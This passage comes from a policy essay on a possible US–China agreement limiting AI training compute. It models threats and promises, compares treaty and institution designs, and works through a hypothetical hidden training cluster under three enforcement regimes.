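- Pacing, with throttling lifted: 40
- Racing while throttled: 30
- Pacing while still throttled: 28

Let q be the chance, in China's view, that the United States would throttle it if it refused the deal, and r the chance that the United States would hold back if it signed. Refusing is worth 45 − 15q and signing is worth 28 + 12r, so China signs when

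15q + 12r ≥ 17

If China is certain that the threat is real (q = 1), it needs to believe there is only a 17% chance that the promise is real. At q = 2/3, it needs to believe there is a 58% chance. At q = 1/3, it must be certain that the promise is real, and below that even certainty is not enough.

Congress could raise q by writing the controls into law, so that a president could not sell exemptions. But this would lower r, because a president could not quickly lift the controls either. Chinese negotiators would have reason to cite the Jackson–Vanik amendment, which Congress passed in 1974 to deny normal trade terms to communist countries that restricted emigration. Russia had met the condition by 1994, but Congress repealed the rule for Russia only in 2012.

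The United States could improve both numbers by making relief automatic and gradual. China would receive another batch of chips each quarter that inspectors confirmed its compliance. China would see early whether Washington was keeping its word, and Washington could stop the next batch if China cheated. The chips could carry location checks and go only to registered sites, which would also extend the monitoring. The drawback is that the chips would make a rival stronger, and China would keep them if the deal collapsed.

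Each side also has reason to doubt that the other wants a deal. In the weeks before the September summit, Trump called AI safety concerns a hoax, according to TechSpot, and repeatedly opposed a slowdown. China's foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's first essay, which urged Washington to impede China, as "fearmongering", according to a Guardian report cited in *Beijing calls the AI slowdown a Cold War playbook* (Linford, 2026). The reaction shows that when an offer is combined with a threat, readers in Beijing may notice only the threat. China Focus discusses why coercive trade tools have failed against China and why cooperation on AI might go better. The United States may have more success if it makes the offer first and lets China infer the consequences of refusing.

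### Five designs for an institution

A deal between the two countries would need an institution to run it, and researchers have published many designs for one. A draft can show that a set of rules fits together, and it lets critics find gaps before a government relies on them. But it can't show that any government would sign, or that the institution would behave as intended. Agreement among designers is also weak evidence, because they read each other's work and none of them has to give anything up. Even a signed declaration shows only what governments were willing to accept at the time, and in 2026 they would accept very little on compute.

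**MIRI's draft treaty** is the strictest. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that the United States and China lead a coalition of countries that would ban dangerous AI research and training runs above 10^24 FLOP, while letting people keep using today's AI. Owners of more than about 16 advanced chips would have to keep them at declared sites, where inspectors could check their use. The coalition would act against countries outside the agreement as well as members that cheat, starting with measures such as sanctions and going as far as force.

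Such a low limit leaves a wide safety margin, because cheats would be worth catching even if they hid far less compute than they need today. It also means inspecting a very large number of owners, including universities and small companies. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for such an agreement doesn't yet exist. Their design depends more than any other on the two leading powers staying on good terms, since nobody could use force against either of them.

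In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI, and a US-led Allied Public-Private Partnership for AI* (2025), Haydn Belfield suggests that countries regulate their own frontier developers. An International AI Agency would check whether each country's rules met a common standard. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, states that sell advanced chips would refuse to supply any country without the agency's certificate.

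This design fills the IAEA's main gap, because a country that lost its certificate would be penalized without a Security Council vote. The agency also would not have to inspect every company. But the penalty works only on countries that import chips. The United States designs most chips, and China is building its own industry. If the agency withdrew the American certificate, it would have to ask American companies to stop selling chips to American customers.

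*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a **conditional treaty** that would allow large training runs unless they proved too dangerous. Developers above a compute threshold would undergo audits of their models, security and management. An international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would oversee the audits and could pause a developer's work if the risks were unacceptable.

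Governments might accept this more readily than a ban, since they give up nothing until an audit goes badly. But the decision then comes when it is hardest to make, after a company has spent heavily on a model and its government wants to use it. The network governments founded in 2024 had ten members, not including China. A Chinese institute would have to join before the network could claim to judge both sides, and American and Chinese testers would then need to agree on what counts as unacceptable.

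**Pooled compute** would put the most dangerous work in one place. In 2023 Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), the only body in the world that would be allowed to develop advanced AI. Its members would ban such work everywhere else. In a softer version, governments would pool their largest clusters under one organisation but keep the power to halt it. They could do so by withholding a new code that the hardware would need every few days to keep running.

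The number of governments needed to halt the work matters a great deal. Suppose ten governments take part, and each has a 5% chance a year of withholding its code for reasons unrelated to safety, such as a trade dispute. If any one of them can halt the work, the chance of such a stoppage is 40% a year. If it takes three, the chance falls to about 1%, but two governments with a well-founded fear could no longer stop the work. Pooling compute makes monitoring simpler in one way, because any large cluster outside the organisation is a breach, whatever it is used for. But it also leaves valuable hardware and model weights within reach of whichever government hosts them.

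**Supplier clubs and technology blocs** need the fewest countries to sign. Pax Silica might become a supplier club if its members added conditions on how chips are used. Other writers imagine a bloc of democracies that sets common safety standards and shares AI among its members. Like CoCom, a club can restrain outsiders but can do little to restrain the country that leads it.

| Design | Who inspects? | Who declares a breach? | Who punishes? | Who can leave? |
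|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft treaty | A technical body, helped by members' intelligence | Members, on the evidence | The coalition, led by the US and China | Members, but the coalition would still act against large training runs |
| Agency with Secure Chips Agreement | National regulators, whom the agency checks | The agency, by refusing a certificate | States that sell chips | Any state that can do without imported chips |
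| Conditional treaty | A network of safety institutes | The network | The network orders a pause, and governments enforce it | Any state, as with most treaties |
| Pooled compute | The organisation's own staff | The organisation or its members | Members halt the shared clusters and close others | A host state could seize its share |
| Supplier club | Suppliers track what they sell | Each supplier, or a vote among them | Suppliers stop deliveries | Any member |

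The designs give a central body the power to inspect more often than the power to punish. Governments have generally done the same, as the IAEA shows. The agency with a chip agreement comes closest to combining both powers, because its decision would trigger a penalty its members had already accepted.

### The argument over centralisation

People were already debating whether one body should govern AI before anyone proposed a treaty on training runs. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, looked for lessons in trade, environmental and other international institutions.

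Political power and efficiency both favour a central body. The World Trade Organization, for example, has so much influence that negotiators of environmental treaties have adapted their texts to avoid conflicting with its rules. When governments have to send experts to a dozen forums, they pay for the same work many times, and poor countries can't afford to attend them all.

But central institutions are slow and can be brittle. In 1947, about twenty countries took eight months to agree on large tariff cuts. The Uruguay Round of trade talks, with well over a hundred countries, lasted from 1986 to 1994. A central body also has to choose between deep commitments and wide membership. Negotiators of the Paris climate agreement kept most of its targets voluntary, partly so that the United States could join without a Senate vote. The shallow-treaty argument applies here too, with wide membership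 making the treaty shallow.

Having several institutions cover the same subject could help or hurt, because states can take an issue to whichever one suits them. Rich countries used this kind of forum shopping to move intellectual property into trade talks, where they had more leverage, but it can also get around a veto. Cihon, Maas and Kemp conclude that the details of the design matter most. They think a well-designed central body could do better than a fragmented system, but locking in a bad one could be worse. They expected fragmentation to persist for the time being, and it has.

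The objection that treaties take too long to negotiate has become more serious since 2020, because one that takes eight years would now arrive several generations of models too late. But this applies mainly to a body that governs AI in general, since a compute agreement could begin with two governments and a single numerical limit. The objection that treaties are brittle is harder to avoid. A threshold set in FLOP goes out of date as algorithms improve, so somebody needs the power to change it without a new ratification, and whoever has that power can also weaken the limit.

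Most later proposals centralise some functions and leave others with states. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho et al., 2023) considers separate institutions for building scientific consensus, setting standards, spreading access and doing safety research. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposes an international body that certifies whole countries, much as aviation authorities assess each other's oversight. Members would refuse imports that depend on AI from countries that fail certification. Belfield's agency applies a similar idea to chips.

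Another dispute is whether membership should be limited to certain states or open to all. Toda Peace Institute's *the limits of a coalition of democracies* objects that Amodei's plan builds governance around a closed group of states and leaves universal participation as a distant aspiration. It argues that a biological weapon designed with AI's help would threaten people in every country, regardless of alliances, and that a system excluding much of the world will struggle to achieve verification and legitimacy.

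Wide membership would make an agreement on AI compute easier to verify. Hidden clusters need land, power and a government willing to overlook them, and a country that had no say in the rules may be willing to provide all three. But wide membership isn't needed at the start, because very few countries could host a frontier training run in 2026, and a deal among them would cover most of the danger. The deal would need to offer other countries something, such as access to AI services, before cheaper training gave many more of them a reason to break the rules.

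A central body that could switch off the world's largest clusters would also be valuable to any government that managed to control it. The English Parliament limited the danger of concentrated power in 1689 by dividing powers that the king had held alone. A compute agency's members could similarly separate the staff who find breaches from the body that rules on them, and give neither the means to use the chips.

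### One hidden cluster under three institutions

An example makes these differences easier to see. Suppose an agreement bans its members from training runs above 10^26 FLOP. Country B secretly installs 100,000 chips in an old aluminium smelter, which already has a large power supply. The site draws about 100 megawatts. Under the earlier assumptions about chip speed, it performs about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP a day and crosses the limit on day 29. B plans to train for 90 days and reach about three times the limit. On day 10, one of country A's satellites photographs cooling equipment that a smelter doesn't need. The later dates are also invented, but they are meant to be generous to each institution.

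Under **a central agency**, Country A passes the photograph to the agency, or the agency buys a similar one from a commercial firm. By day 15 its analysts have ruled out the obvious innocent explanations, and the agency demands entry within 48 hours. If B lets the inspectors in on day 17, they find the cluster. A week later the board decides by majority vote, and B has no veto. The agency orders B to shut down the site, keeps the deposit B paid when it joined, and tells chipmakers to stop deliveries. B switches off the cluster on day 25, when the run is 28% complete and still below the limit.

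But B could refuse to let inspectors in. A well-written treaty would treat the refusal as a breach, so the penalties would still follow on about day 24. They would not stop the run, and the agency would have no military force to stop it. If the agency had only the IAEA's powers, its board would refer the case to the Security Council, where B or an ally might have a veto. The UN imposed broad sanctions on North Korea about fourteen years after inspectors caught its false declaration.

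**Under a league**, Country A has to decide whether to share a photograph that shows how good its satellites are. It shares the photograph on day 30. B says that the smelter is being refitted, and some members want evidence that doesn't come from B's main rival. The league meets on day 60. If its rules require unanimity, B can block a decision, and even if B can't vote, a single ally can block it. A majority might ask members to impose sanctions, but each would decide for itself whether to comply. The run ends on day 90, and the first serious sanctions begin a month later.

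The one advantage of a league is that A can respond alone. On day 11, it could begin its own large training run without asking anybody. This would be faster than any response from the agency, but it would also end the agreement, and the suspected site might turn out to be a real smelter with a new cooling system.

**A supplier club.** The club might notice the chips before B switched them on. Suppose B moved the 100,000 chips from its registered stock of two million, leaving 5% missing. If the club asks B to present 60 registered chips picked at random, there is a 95% chance that at least one will be missing. A monthly request would probably catch B while it was still installing the chips. If B made the chips itself or bought them from smugglers, they were never on the register, so these requests would not reveal them.

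The supplier countries' governments would then decide whether to stop selling. They could suspend export licences within days, but any essential supplier could refuse, and the chipmakers would lose a large customer. The suspension would not affect the smelter. If B's stock of chips would otherwise have doubled in a year, six months without deliveries would leave it with about 29% less compute than it would have had. B might consider the model worth the loss of compute.

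| | Central agency | League | Supplier club |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who notices? | Agency staff, or a member who tells them | A member with good satellites | Suppliers, if the chips are on the register |
| Who decides? | The board, by majority | All members, then each for itself | The governments of supplier countries |
| Who can block? | B, by closing the gate | B or any ally of B | Any essential supplier |
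| What penalty? | Shutdown order, lost deposit, no new chips | Whatever each member chooses | No new chips |
| How soon? | About day 24 | About day 120, unless A acts alone | Days after discovery, but the harm builds over months |

None of the three can stop the run if B is determined to finish it. The central agency does best because its members agreed on the penalty beforehand and gave B no vote, and a league could copy both rules. The club's random checks would also help the other two, since they might reveal the missing chips before training began.

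If B is the United States or China, most of these penalties become doubtful. Neither country would leave a large enough deposit with a party it didn't trust, and each could put pressure on the board's members or the suppliers. The two would need a response that either could carry out alone without ending the agreement. They might agree that if one refuses an inspection for more than 48 hours, the other may immediately start a training run of the same size. Each would keep a cluster ready for this and could use it to serve customers in the meantime.

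In the example, A would start its run on day 17, so B would gain a 17-day lead from its 90-day project. This is the kind of restorative measure that Iklé thought too mild. It is mild, but it sharply reduces what B can gain by cheating once A has noticed. A small extra penalty, such as the loss of the next batch of chips, could then deter B. The arrangement would fail if B could hide the site for the whole 90 days, or if a 17-day lead were enough to win.
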